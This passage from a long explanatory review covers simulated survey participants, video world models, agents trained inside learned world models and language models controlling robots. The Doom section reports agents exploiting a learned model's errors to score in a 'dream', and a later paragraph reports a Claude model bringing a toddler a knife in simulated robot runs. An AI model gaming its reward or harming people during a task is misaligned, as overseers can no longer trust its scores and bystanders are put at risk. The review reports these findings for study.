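Simulated participants usually vary less than real ones. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) notes the same problem in a well-known set of digital twins. In the group discussions, the agents' final answers were also closer together than people's in two of the three tasks.

Simulated answers that vary too little can distort an effect even when their averages are right. Researchers often calculate a standardized effect by dividing the difference between two averages by the standard deviation of the answers. If a letter raises the average answer by 1 point and people's answers have a standard deviation of 3 points, the standardized effect is 0.33. If the simulated answers have the same averages but a standard deviation of only 1.5 points, the standardized effect is 0.67.

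Treatments can also affect groups differently. For example, a message that persuades young people and annoys older ones may have an average effect of zero. Zhu and colleagues checked 108 combinations of a treatment effect and a personal characteristic, such as a demographic trait or an attitude. The human and simulated results agreed in 91, but in all of these the characteristic made no clear difference. In six others, people showed a clear difference that the simulation missed. The simulation showed a difference in the remaining 11 that people did not. In the working paper on the 70 survey experiments, GPT-4 was similarly weak at predicting how effects vary with gender and ethnicity.

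Newer models may do better. Hoq and Weninger calculated how much the accuracy labels changed ratings for 63 combinations of headline, label and political affiliation. The changes in GPT-5.2's ratings had a correlation of 0.86 with the changes in people's ratings. But much of this agreement could come from the headlines and labels, which the model could read, rather than from differences between the people.

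### Outside the survey

Survey experiments suit a language model unusually well because both the treatment and the response are text. In the working paper, GPT-4's simulated participants were much worse at predicting the results of field experiments, which measure what people do in ordinary life, than those of survey experiments. One difficulty is that people are more likely to say they would donate than to actually donate.

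The direction of the error also varies between settings. In Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, GPT-4o-mini predicted how often a typical user would click on different versions of news headlines. The predicted effects were only 39 percent as large as those measured in thousands of real tests. In the survey experiments, GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, so halving a new set of predictions wouldn't reliably correct them.

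Direct forecasts look more promising here. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes a study in which GPT-4 chose among possible outcomes of 319 published field experiments and was right about 78 percent of the time, though less often for studies about gender or those done outside the West. Some of these experiments may have been in GPT-4's training data. Vivalt's forecasts mostly avoid this problem, and they covered purchases and policies such as banning phones in schools. They are the best evidence so far that language models can predict effects on behaviour and not only on survey answers, but they don't depend on simulated participants.

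### Correcting simulated answers with real ones

Hullman and colleagues argue that a model's success on past experiments can't justify using it in place of people in a new one. Even a small error can bias the result if it differs between the groups being compared. They cite a test in which a model labelled 90 percent of cases correctly, but the estimate based on its labels was off by about 30 percent. The 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

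They see two safer uses. Researchers can use simulations to decide which experiments to run, and then run them with people. Or they can combine a small human sample with a large simulated one and use the people to correct the model. One such method, prediction-powered inference, calculates:

corrected effect = human effect − λ × (simulated effect for the same people − simulated effect for the whole population)

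The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the simulation counts. Suppose a letter raises answers by 0.8 points among 200 volunteers, while a model predicts an effect of 1.6 points for people like them and 1.4 for the population as a whole. The model's predictions are evidently too large, but it may still be right that volunteers respond more strongly than other people. Setting λ to 1 subtracts the full predicted difference of 0.2 points, so the corrected effect is 0.6 points. If the model doubles every effect, a weight of 0.5 is better because it halves that difference, which gives 0.7.

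This method can use a biased model without biasing the result, at least when the human sample is large enough and represents the right population. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, developed software that helps researchers divide a budget between real participants and predictions. But the gains in precision have been modest. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of moral dilemmas that added 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones. The result was no more precise than one from 11,275 human decisions alone.

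Zhu and colleagues found even less benefit. With a quarter of the human data from the individual experiments, the average error in the treatment effect was 0.086 without the simulation and 0.085 with it. They then drew human samples that contained too many people of one type, where simulating everyone else should help most. Adjusting the estimate with the simulation moved it in the right direction in 53.9 percent of draws, but often too far, and reduced the error in only 40.7 percent. On average, the estimates were more accurate without the simulated participants.

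Some researchers hope to simulate people they can't easily survey, such as political elites, small minorities or people in the past. Correcting the simulated answers requires real answers from the same population, so it is hardest to do for the groups where simulation would save the most work.

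## What models trained on video add to reading

A video of a glass falling off a table records timing that a novelist would leave out. At 24 frames per second, a fall of 0.4 seconds fills about ten frames, and the glass moves further in each frame than in the one before. A model that learns to predict the later frames must in some form learn how quickly falling objects speed up, even if no caption states the rate. Some video models predict the future images, while others predict only a compressed representation of them.

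### Predicting the next image

To train a model to predict images, researchers give it part of a video and compare its continuation with the real one. The simplest comparison goes pixel by pixel:

error = average of (predicted brightness − actual brightness)²

This measure works badly when several futures are possible. If a pencil balanced on its point falls left in half of the training videos and right in the other half, the prediction with the smallest average error shows a faint pencil on each side. Most video generators avoid this with a method called diffusion. During training, a program adds random noise to real frames and the model learns to remove it. To generate a video, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until it has a sharp video in which the pencil falls one way. Earlier frames or a written prompt steer the result.

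Because a video model has to draw everything, it can learn details that hardly anyone writes down. When asked for a basketball bouncing downstairs, Google's Veo 3 can generate a ball that deforms realistically on impact, according to *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025).

### Predicting a description of the future

Drawing everything is also wasteful. If a ball rolls past a tree on a windy day, an image model has to draw every leaf, although the leaves are unpredictable and have no effect on the ball. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, can leave them out. One part of it, the encoder, turns each image into a vector z that describes the scene. Another part, the predictor F, estimates the next description from the current one and, in models built for planning, from the action a:

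prediction error = ‖F(z now, a) − z next‖²

The double bars stand for the distance between the two descriptions. Training adjusts both the encoder and the predictor, so the encoder tends to keep what is predictable, such as the ball's position, and drop the leaves.

If the encoder gives every image the same description, the prediction error is zero but the model is useless, a failure researchers call collapse. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by adding a penalty that grows when the descriptions of different images stop spreading out in a bell-shaped cloud.

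Shorter descriptions also make planning faster. In one comparison that *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) cites, a JEPA planner took about 16 seconds to choose an action, while a planner that generated images took about 4 minutes. But the shorter descriptions are vectors, so people can't tell by looking at them whether the model still represents the glass.

### What a camera doesn't record

Neither kind of model gets forces or weights directly from video. Suppose a lump of clay moving at 3 metres per second hits a stationary lump, and the two stick together and move on at 1 metre per second. Momentum, which is mass times velocity, stays the same:

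first mass × 3 = (first mass + second mass) × 1

The second lump must therefore be twice as heavy as the first. But lumps of 50 and 100 grams would move exactly the same way as lumps of 5 and 10 kilograms, so the motion alone doesn't show how hard they hit each other. A model has to estimate the weights from how the lumps look, and its estimate will be wrong if one of them is hollow.

Video can also leave causes ambiguous. A door may slide open whenever someone walks up to it, either because it has a sensor or because a guard off camera presses a button. A person standing there could find out by walking up when the guard is away. A model that only watches can find out only if another video shows what happens then. The survey *World Models* (2026) treats it as an open question whether watching enough video can produce a true model of how an environment works, or whether a system has to intervene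 in it.

Zhu Jun, who founded the Chinese video-generation company Shengshu, describes the data as a pyramid in 科技日报's *世界模型* (2026), a newspaper article on world models. Internet video forms the base and shows that objects don't vanish and cups don't float upwards. The top is a much smaller amount of data from robots handling things. It shows whether a certain grip will slip or a certain force will break the object, as in the case of the child's wet glass.

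### Copying the closest example

*How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of whether video models learn physical laws. The researchers trained video generators on simulated films of simple shapes moving and colliding on a flat background. A program made the films from laws such as the conservation of energy, so the researchers could produce as many as they wanted and knew how each should continue.

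The models generalised perfectly to new videos within the range of the training data, and they improved at new combinations of familiar elements as the researchers scaled up the training. They failed on videos outside the training range.

Kang and colleagues found that in unfamiliar cases the video models predicted by recall, imitating the closest training example instead of applying a general rule. Colour mattered most in deciding which example was closest, followed by size, velocity and shape. If such a model had trained on slow red balls and fast blue ones, it might show a fast red ball slowing down, because it would match colour before speed.

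Real video is much more varied than these films, so a large model has closer examples to copy and will fail less often, even if it hasn't learned the law. The experiment is two years old, and its models were far smaller than today's commercial generators.

### Accidents that the models prevented

Newer tests use realistic video. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) breaks each prompt into simple questions about the resulting video and scores the answers from 0 to 1. OpenAI's Sora 2 scored 0.95 for showing the right objects but only 0.69 for physics, and Veo 3 scored 0.98 and 0.68. In *Physion-Eval* (2026), human experts reviewed videos from five leading generators and found at least one physical mistake in 83.3 percent of third-person videos and 93.5 percent of first-person videos.

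These scores are hard to convert into a measure of prediction. A single glitch anywhere fails a video in Physion-Eval, even if the main event is right. A video can also be right for the wrong reason. As *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out, a generated apple may fall because the model has captured how apples move, or just because the prompt said it falls.

A test from November 2026 avoids much of this by using accidents that really happened. Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming in Distribution*, collected 1,487 clips of people tripping, spilling things or making mistakes while cooking. They cut each clip at the point of no return, when the accident had become unavoidable, and had video models continue it. For a subset of 510 clips, human reviewers judged whether the same event happened in the continuation as in the real video. In a second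 version, the prompt included a warning from an AI model that had analysed only the part before the cut:

| Video model | Same event, no warning (%) | Same event, with warning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wan-2.7 | 14.0 | 62.2 |
| Cosmos3-Super | 10.0 | 16.2 |
| PixVerse | 8.3 | 9.3 |
| Wan-VACE | 6.8 | 19.4 |

Without a warning, the models usually turned the scene back into a routine one. For example, a child who had begun to stumble might run on. Peddi and colleagues blame the training data, in which calm, ordinary motion is much more common than accidents. The taxi networks that were trained only on perfect routes had the same weakness.

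The jump to 62.2 percent shows that Wan-2.7 could draw many of these accidents but did not predict them. The warning stated what was about to go wrong and what would probably follow, so the model that wrote it had already done much of the predicting. The result therefore doesn't show that Wan-2.7 could predict the accidents with a little help. The 62.2 percent figure is also imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from 46 to 78 percent.

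Nobody asked people to predict the same clips, so it is unclear how far below human performance 14 percent is. The people who marked the points of no return could step through the whole video, which makes an accident look more inevitable than it did at the time. Some models also used very little footage. Cosmos3-Super used only the last fifth of a second before the cut, which is often too short to tell a stumble from a step.

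Automatic scoring would make larger tests possible, but it is not yet reliable. The AI judge that agreed best with the human reviewers was right on 76.7 percent of clips, less than the 78.3 percent a judge would have scored by always answering "different outcome". *PVBench* (2026) tries to reduce reliance on such judges by measuring how objects in a generated video move.

### Simulating in short steps

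A model that can predict half a second ahead might be able to predict two seconds ahead by repeating the step four times. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Chain-of-Time* with two image generators, OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Nano Banana Pro. One of the researchers, Tomer Ullman, has long defended the idea of a mental physics engine.

Each generator received five pictures of a scene, taken half a second apart, and had to draw the scene two seconds after the last one. The nine types of scene included bouncing balls, pendulums, pulleys and liquids. The generator drew the final picture either directly or after one or three intermediate pictures. Each new picture became part of the input for the next, so the pictures carried the state of the scene from one step to the next. Software then measured how far the ball or water level was from its true position.

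More steps generally gave smaller errors. In the four types of scene with the most complicated motion, errors grew slightly but consistently from one picture to the next, as they should if each prediction builds on the one before. Both results fit simulation better than recall of a final picture. But a generator that draws four pictures does about four times as much computation, and Wang and colleagues did not include a control that used the same amount of computation in another way.

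The result seems to conflict with the finding that drawing intermediate pictures made o3 worse at assembling shapes, and with MentisOculi, where even correct pictures did not help. The tasks may explain the difference. In Chain-of-Time the answer is a picture, so the model never has to turn its drawing into a verbal conclusion. The scenes also change smoothly, so the next picture is always close to one already in the input. Two seconds is a short time, though, and small errors could become large over a minute.

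### Genie 4

The most advanced public system that predicts images is Genie 4, which Google DeepMind released in October 2026. You describe a world or supply a picture, and it generates a moving scene with sound that you can explore. While it runs, you can turn the camera, change the weather or introduce a new character by typing a sentence. Its predecessor, Genie 3, generated 24 frames per second, each based on up to a minute of earlier ones, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*. Each session is a rollout in which every state is an image and the user supplies the actions.

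*Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that scenes can stay consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as in Genie 3. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* gives a more cautious figure of "around a minute" for continuous interaction. It also says that objects can shift or drift over time, especially after several complicated changes, and that interactions between several independent characters are still a research problem.

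Genie 4 relies on a Gemini language model to work out complicated events. The language model breaks the user's request into smaller steps, monitors the scene as it develops and adjusts the steps if the user changes something. In an experiment with robots, Gemini 4 Argon wrote a plan for a task and passed each step to Genie 4 as a caption while the scene was running. The language model therefore determines much of what happens, while the video model works out what it looks like.

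Google DeepMind's demonstrations therefore reveal little about prediction. One prompt describes a robot arm that drips liquid into a laboratory plate, "triggering tiny electric sparks". A real pipette would produce no sparks, but a film-maker who asks for them wants to see them. A system built to follow such prompts has to break the laws of physics when the prompt contradicts them. To test Genie 4 as a simulator, someone would have to start it from a real scene, leave the outcome out of the prompt and compare the result with what happened, as Peddi and colleagues did with other models.

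### Planning a route at three levels

AMI Labs, the Paris company that the computer scientist Yann LeCun founded after leaving Meta, has taken the other approach. Its H-JEPA came out on 5 October 2026, according to French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026). It stacks several JEPAs. Each level has its own description of the scene, and each step covers twice as much time as a step at the level below.

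Zhang and colleagues tested the model in several simulated environments, including a maze that a four-legged robot has to cross. The robot's legs swing much faster than its body moves along the corridors, so their exact position soon becomes unpredictable, while the robot's rough location stays predictable. The model's higher levels learned to keep the location and drop most of the detail about the legs, though nobody had specified which to keep.

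To plan a route, the system encodes a picture of the current scene and a picture of the goal. The top level searches for a series of coarse movements predicted to end as close as possible to the goal. The first state on this route becomes a target for the level below, which searches for finer movements that reach it, and so on down to the commands for the legs. The robot carries out a few commands, then the system takes a new picture and plans again.

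With three levels, the robot succeeded in 73 percent of tasks, compared with 18 percent for a single-level model, and planning took less computation. A fourth level reduced the success rate to 63 percent. A planner that worked at several time scales but used the same description at each did only slightly more than half as well as the three-level system. When the researchers used the top level's description only to measure the distance to the goal, without dividing up the route, the robot succeeded in 22 percent of tasks. In this maze, the system evidently needed both the intermediate targets and the simpler descriptions.

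The advantage doesn't extend to every task. The three-level model did badly at pushing a T-shaped block, probably because the recordings were so short that it could use only 58 percent of the single-level model's training examples. H-JEPA's search is also slow. It tries between 25 and 800 sequences of actions at each level and refines them up to 90 times, according to *WARP-JEPA* (2026), which replaces the search with a network that proposes plans in a single pass.

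The most informative failure came with DROID, a collection of videos of people operating real robot arms in many rooms. A model trained only on prediction collapsed and scored zero. A room hardly changes during a video, which makes it the easiest thing to predict, so the encoder described the room and left out the arm. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by also training the model to work out which action connected two successive descriptions, which forced the encoder to include the arm. This training requires a record of the operator's commands, which ordinary video doesn't contain.

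Even with this change, Zhang and colleagues only compared planned arm movements with those of the human operators, and have not yet had H-JEPA control a physical robot. H-JEPA also cannot simulate a situation from a written description, because its starting point and goal are both pictures. The researchers list goals expressed in words as future work.

### Is text too thin?

LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who founded the company World Labs, are the best-known critics of relying on language. Language models learn the statistical structure of text, whereas "world models learn the statistical structure of space and time," Li wrote in an essay quoted in ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). LeCun said on a podcast that a world model lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions".

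TeamDay's *Yann LeCun on AMI, World Models, and Why LLMs Aren't Enough* summarises the comparison of text and video data that LeCun uses to support his position. All the text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, the same as 15,000 hours of video. People upload that much video to YouTube in half an hour, and a child is awake for roughly that long in its first four years.

Bytes are a poor measure of how much a model can learn from video or text. Most of a video frame repeats the one before it, and a sentence can convey what is hard to extract from any number of videos. A physics textbook, for example, gives the law of conservation of energy in one line. Kang and colleagues gave their models an unlimited supply of videos that obeyed such laws, but the models still did not learn to apply the laws outside the range they had seen in training. Video is better for learning facts that people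 don't bother to write down, such as how a ball flattens when it lands.

LeCun also makes a separate claim about design, which AMI Labs' *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026) sets out. It argues that much sensor data is unpredictable and that for such data "generative approaches do not work well". By contrast, Google DeepMind and OpenAI expect a world model to form inside a large network if it trains on enough video, 3D simulations and other material besides text, according to Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*. Google DeepMind gives its language models a central role in Genie 4, where they "provide the complex reasoning needed to help maintain a simulation's coherence and continuity".

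Defenders of language models can also point to predicted limits that the models have passed, such as Bender and Koller's bear example. This is evidence against the view that language models have reached a dead end, but it does little to show that text alone would have been enough, because the leading models also train on images. Text-only models' weak ratings of touch and movement support LeCun and Li on that narrower point.

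The argument about design is unresolved. Genie 4 generates every frame and can keep a detailed world fairly stable for a minute or more, which is evidence against the view that generation works badly for video. H-JEPA plans well in a maze with a fixed camera and background. No published test seems to have compared the two models on the same scenes and goals.

Zhu Jun expects language models and world models to merge because he thinks neither can lead to general intelligence alone. The accident videos give this view some support, since Wan-2.7 did well only after a model that works with both language and images supplied a description of what was about to go wrong.

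## Practising in a learned world model instead of the real world

A robot that learns to carry wet glasses by trial and error will drop a lot of them. With a world model that predicts what each movement will do, it could make most of these mistakes in simulation instead. Researchers call this training in imagination, and it reduces the number of attempts the learner has to make in the real environment. But researchers need data to train the world model, usually records of attempts that a person or another program has already made.

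### The training loop

Researchers first record camera images, the actions that followed and what happened next in the real environment. They use these recordings to train a world model to predict the next state from the current state and an action. The agent then practises inside the model. It chooses an action, the model predicts the result, and the agent chooses again until the rollout ends. Another predictor estimates whether the rollout succeeded, and reinforcement learning makes the agent more likely to repeat actions that led to predicted success.

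Researchers test the agent's skill in the real environment only after it has practised in the world model. If the skill doesn't work there, they can record the failures, retrain the world model on them and start again. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) treats a 2018 video game experiment as an early milestone for this method, though the experiment also exposed the method's main weakness.

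### Fireballs that never came

In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to stay alive in a room in the game Doom while monsters threw fireballs at it. Their training data from the real game was 10,000 rounds played by a program that chose its actions at random. One network learned to compress each image into 64 numbers, and a second learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player was about to die. A tiny controller then practised entirely inside the second network's predictions, which Ha and Schmidhuber called a dream. In the real game, the controller survived for about 31 seconds on average, longer than the 20 seconds that counted as solving the task.

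Some earlier controllers had learned to move in ways that stopped the predicted monsters from firing or made a fireball vanish as it formed. This was useless in the real game, where no movement has these effects.

An imperfect world model makes such tricks very likely. Suppose an agent compares 1,000 strategies that would all survive for exactly 10 seconds in the real game, and the model's prediction for each is off by a random amount, typically about 2 seconds. The errors average out to zero, but the agent picks the strategy with the highest prediction. That prediction will be about 16 or 17 seconds, but the strategy will still survive for only 10. If the agent compares a million strategies, the highest prediction rises to about 20 seconds because the agent has found a larger error, not a better strategy.

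Training can also push the agent into situations that the recordings don't cover, where the model is least accurate. The Doom controller had a further advantage because it could read the internal state of the network generating the simulated game.

Ha and Schmidhuber made the tricks harder to find by making the dream more random. The table converts their average scores to seconds:

| Randomness setting | Survival in the dream | Survival in the real game |
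|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 60 | 6 |
| 0.50 | 59 | 6 |
| 1.00 | 33 | 25 |
| 1.15 | 26 | 31 |
| 1.30 | 21 | 22 |

When randomness was at its lowest setting, the monsters in the learned model never fired, whatever the agent did. The agent got a nearly perfect score there but did no better in the real game than one acting at random. With more randomness, a trick that exploited one particular error in the model no longer worked reliably, but too much randomness made the model too hard to learn from.

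The sim-to-real gap is the loss of performance when an agent moves from a simulation to the real world. Here the gap was 54 seconds at the lowest setting, but at a setting of 1.15 the agent did better in the real game than in the dream. A high score inside a learned model is therefore no evidence of skill until someone tests the agent outside it.

### Diamonds from other people's practice

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, applied the method to Minecraft, a game in which players dig and build in a world of blocks. Their agent, Dreamer 4, had to find a diamond, which takes many steps, such as gathering wood and making better and better tools. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of play by human contractors, including a record of their mouse and keyboard actions,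 and was not allowed to practise in the game.

The agent began by imitating the contractors and then improved by reinforcement learning in its world model. Several features of the design limit the exploitation of errors. Each imagined rollout starts from a recorded moment. The training also penalises the agent for moving too far from the behaviour it learned by imitation:

training loss = loss from imagined practice + 0.3 × distance from imitated behaviour

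This keeps the agent closer to situations the recordings cover, but it also limits how far the agent can improve on the people it learned from.

A subtler risk is that a world model trained mostly on recordings in which players got what they wanted might predict success whatever the agent did. Hafner and colleagues therefore trained the model's predictions on an ordinary sample of play rather than a selection of successes. They also withheld the agent's task from the model, so that only the agent's actions could directly affect the predicted future. To make rollouts more stable, they slightly corrupted the past frames given to the model, much as Liu and colleagues did with their orbit network.

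Dreamer 4 found diamonds in 7 of 1,000 one-hour episodes of Minecraft. This is poor by human standards, but no earlier agent had found any by learning only from recordings. It made an iron pickaxe, the tool needed to mine diamonds, in 29 percent of episodes, compared with 11 percent for an agent that started from Gemma 3, a Google model trained on text and images, and then learned by imitation. Even before any imagined practice, imitation worked better when it started from Dreamer 4's world model than from Gemma 3. For this task, learning to predict video of the game was evidently more useful than Gemma's broader knowledge.

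An earlier Dreamer, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), found diamonds without any human recordings, but it took 100 million steps in the game itself, or about 1,400 hours of play at 20 steps per second. Dreamer 4 didn't have to practise in the game because it learned from recordings of other players. The two agents differ in too many ways for a close comparison, but the amounts of real experience they used are similar in scale.

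When the researchers kept all the video but only 100 hours of the recorded actions, the world model predicted the effects of actions nearly as well as with all of them, scoring 85 percent on one measure of image accuracy and 100 percent on another. It could also predict the effects of actions in two regions of the game where it had seen video but no recorded actions. But a model that had never seen one of these regions, an underworld of lava and red blocks, predicted it poorly.

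The contractors' recordings also included the events used in training to detect when a task had succeeded, and the researchers supplied the order of intermediate tasks that leads to a diamond. In imagined practice, the agent therefore learned to carry out a plan that people had already worked out.

### How long a dream stays coherent

People also played inside Dreamer 4's world model, without the real game running. They completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall, compared with 5 in the best earlier model tested. The earlier model often added large structures after a player placed a few blocks. However, Dreamer 4's model could use only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes changed.

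*Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) tested memory directly. Agents explored new simulated worlds for 512 steps, and the world model had to predict what a room would look like when the agent returned to it. All four models tested could use stored information about earlier scenes when that information came only from the real simulator. When the history also included the models' own predictions, two of the four lost almost all of this ability.

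How long a world model stays accurate limits which skills an agent can practise in it. A robot can practise gripping a glass in a model that stays accurate for a few seconds. If it practises clearing a table, the model must also keep the first glass in the cupboard where the robot put it.

### Sixty-two hours of robot data

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) tested a learned world model on physical robots. The model's encoder learned from more than a million hours of video, mostly from YouTube, of people doing all kinds of things. The researchers then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm that people operated by remote control. The recordings included both failed and successful attempts.

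V-JEPA 2 uses its world model to plan rather than to practise. Like H-JEPA, it plans while it works, towards a photograph of the goal. Before each real movement, it tries out hundreds of possible ones in the model, and afterwards it plans again from a new picture.

The researchers tested V-JEPA 2 in two laboratories that did not appear in the robot recordings, with ten attempts per task in each. It always reached the target position. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80 percent of attempts, and a box in 65 percent. Octo, a robot model that had learned by imitation from more robot data, succeeded in 15 and 10 percent of attempts on the same two tasks. Grasping an object without moving it to a new place was harder to plan from a single goal picture, and V-JEPA 2 succeeded in 65 percent of attempts with the cup and only 25 percent with the box.

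Taking new pictures often helps a robot make up for errors in its model. In one test, the correct movement was 10 centimetres to one side, but the model's predictions pointed to a movement of about 5 centimetres in the same direction. A robot that planned the whole route in advance would stop short, but one that takes a new picture after each movement can cover the remaining distance.

The system still needed robot recordings in addition to the million hours of video, because ordinary video doesn't show how a command to this arm changes the scene. Even with 62 hours of those recordings, some real trial and error remained. The model had to infer from the picture which way the arm would move, so the researchers tried different camera positions by hand until they found one that worked well. They also gave the system two extra photographs for each task of moving an object, showing the object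 in the gripper and then near its destination.

The most prominent robot results of late 2026 come from models that choose a robot's movements directly from pictures and instructions.

### Brackets on a production line

In November, Google DeepMind introduced a model of this kind, which takes in images and language and outputs actions (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Apollo 2 humanoid robots used it on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robots took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and put them into containers in the order the line needed, with a 96 percent success rate. A second Gemini model kept track of the overall job, while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands.

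The model needed further training for the job. Jeff Cardenas, the chief executive of the robots' maker, Apptronik, said that a few weeks of it brought a large improvement and that performance dropped only slightly on the real production line, according to the Chinese business newspaper 科创板日报. This is encouraging evidence that a skill can be moved into a factory, but he gave no figure for the drop. The companies also haven't published the number of attempts, so it's unclear how precise the 96 percent figure is. If the robots succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80 to nearly 100 percent, compared with about 95 to 97 percent if they succeeded in 960 of 1,000.

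What counts as an attempt also matters. If each bracket is one attempt and a container holds ten, the robot would fill only about 66 percent of containers without a mistake.

The same model did less well on other jobs. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists success rates of 93 percent for closing a toolbox lid, 75 percent for taking down a hanging mug and 52 percent for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The model's predecessor had never succeeded at the toolbox or dustpan tasks.

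### Language models with bodies

General-purpose language models can now control robots too, although they were not built for it. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), models wrote and ran code to control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model had five practice episodes per task and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then faced ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and details.

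GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra always managed to play a given melody on a toy piano, add a number on an abacus and fit a part onto a cart. Every model could also walk the robot to a goal. These four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes. Loading a dishwasher was much harder, and the models together got only five dishes into the rack in 90 episodes. No model finished an episode with any laundry in the washing machine.

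Part of this pattern is consistent with what text describes. Books explain how to read a melody or add on an abacus, but not how a damp shirt folds over a robot's fingers. However, Astra fitted a part onto a cart every time, which is a counterexample because that task also requires accurate movement.

Models sometimes fail to use knowledge they have. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated test in which a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. It lifted the pot properly after someone told it to use the handles. Chlapanis and colleagues found a similar gap between what models can state when asked and what they bring up unprompted.

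The four general models in this test were better than specialised robot models at following instructions and judging space, but a specialised model beat all of them at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. The general models also depended heavily on feedback on their actions. Without information about how far a movement had missed its target, their success at following instructions fell from 90 to 80 percent, and the average number of planning decisions more than doubled.

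An experiment by the data company Toloka also suggests that descriptions are a poor substitute for this feedback. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, had GPT-6 Astra control a real two-armed robot. When it worked from camera images, it succeeded in 90 percent of attempts on a test of selecting the right object, compared with 30 percent for conventional control software. When it chose ready-made movements based on text descriptions, it succeeded in only 25 percent of attempts on an easier test. Some of this difference may be due to the ready-made movements rather than the missing images.

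A model that knows the right thing to do in a described situation may still fail to do it when controlling a robot. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) gave five Claude models the same everyday situations as written scenarios and as tasks for a simulated robot. The models almost always behaved well in the written scenarios. With the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so such errors would be rarer in ordinary use. The contrast still matters because a written scenario states facts that a model controlling a robot has to notice for itself.

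Robot models are improving very fast. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from a company that runs a leaderboard of these models, reports that language models now hold the top two places. On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 17 to 25 percent over a year, then to 43 percent in the next three months. Most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

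### Why 61 is not worse than 96

The two headline figures measure different things. Astra's 61 percent is an average over ten very different tasks in unfamiliar rooms, after five practice episodes for each. Gemini's 96 percent is for one repetitive job after weeks of further training. Astra's scores on individual tasks ranged from zero for the laundry to 100 percent for the abacus, so its average depends on which tasks Artificial Analysis chose.

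Gemini's robots were physical and handled real metal, whereas Astra's robot existed only in a physics simulator, and the test doesn't measure how much of its skill would carry over to a physical humanoid. Astra's result is therefore better evidence of breadth and quick learning, while Gemini's is better evidence of useful work in the real world. Both systems needed experience of acting, although Astra needed very little for each task.

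### What a capable agent must know

These results don't settle whether an agent that acts well must have a world model inside it or could just have learned which action suits which situation. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals that take many steps, its choices must contain an approximate model of its environment.

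The proof works by giving the agent a choice between two goals it can't achieve together. Suppose a robot flips a bottle that sometimes lands upright. You ask it to choose between getting at most 20 upright landings in 100 flips and getting more than 20, and it chooses more than 20. You then raise the 20 until the robot switches to the other goal. If it switches at about 30, the bottle must land upright about 30 percent of the time. You learn this from the robot's choices, without asking it to predict anything.

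Suppose the agent achieves every goal with up to n stages at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. Then for an event with true probability P, the error in the recovered probability is at most:

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The error is at most 0.25 for goals with up to 11 stages, and at most about 0.08 for goals with up to 101, if the event has a probability of 0.5 and the agent does at least 80 percent as well as possible. Longer goals therefore require a more accurate model. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that optimizes only for the next moment doesn't need an accurate model, because it has to identify the action most likely to work but not how likely that is.

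The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that its rules never change, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the agent sees the whole state. The last assumption fails for a robot in a kitchen, which sees only part of the room. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random.

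The recovered model may still be wrong about rare events, because an agent can do well on most goals without knowing their probabilities accurately. The theorem also does not show that the agent simulates anything. The agent's choices contain the information, but the agent may never use it to run a rollout. The theorem does not establish where the information came from, which could be text, video or practice.

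The theorem also shows only that an agent that acts well enough has a model. An agent with a model may still act badly. Someone who has just learned the rules of chess can predict exactly how any move will change the board, but will still lose to an experienced player. Dreamer 4 reached its goals more often after practising in its world model, even though the model itself had not changed.

Finding good actions can be difficult even with a perfect model. V-JEPA 2 had up to 18 steps to move an object. With only ten movements to choose from at each step, there would be 10¹⁸ possible sequences, far too many to check. This is one reason V-JEPA 2 needed photographs of the intermediate stages.

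## How far thought can replace trial and error

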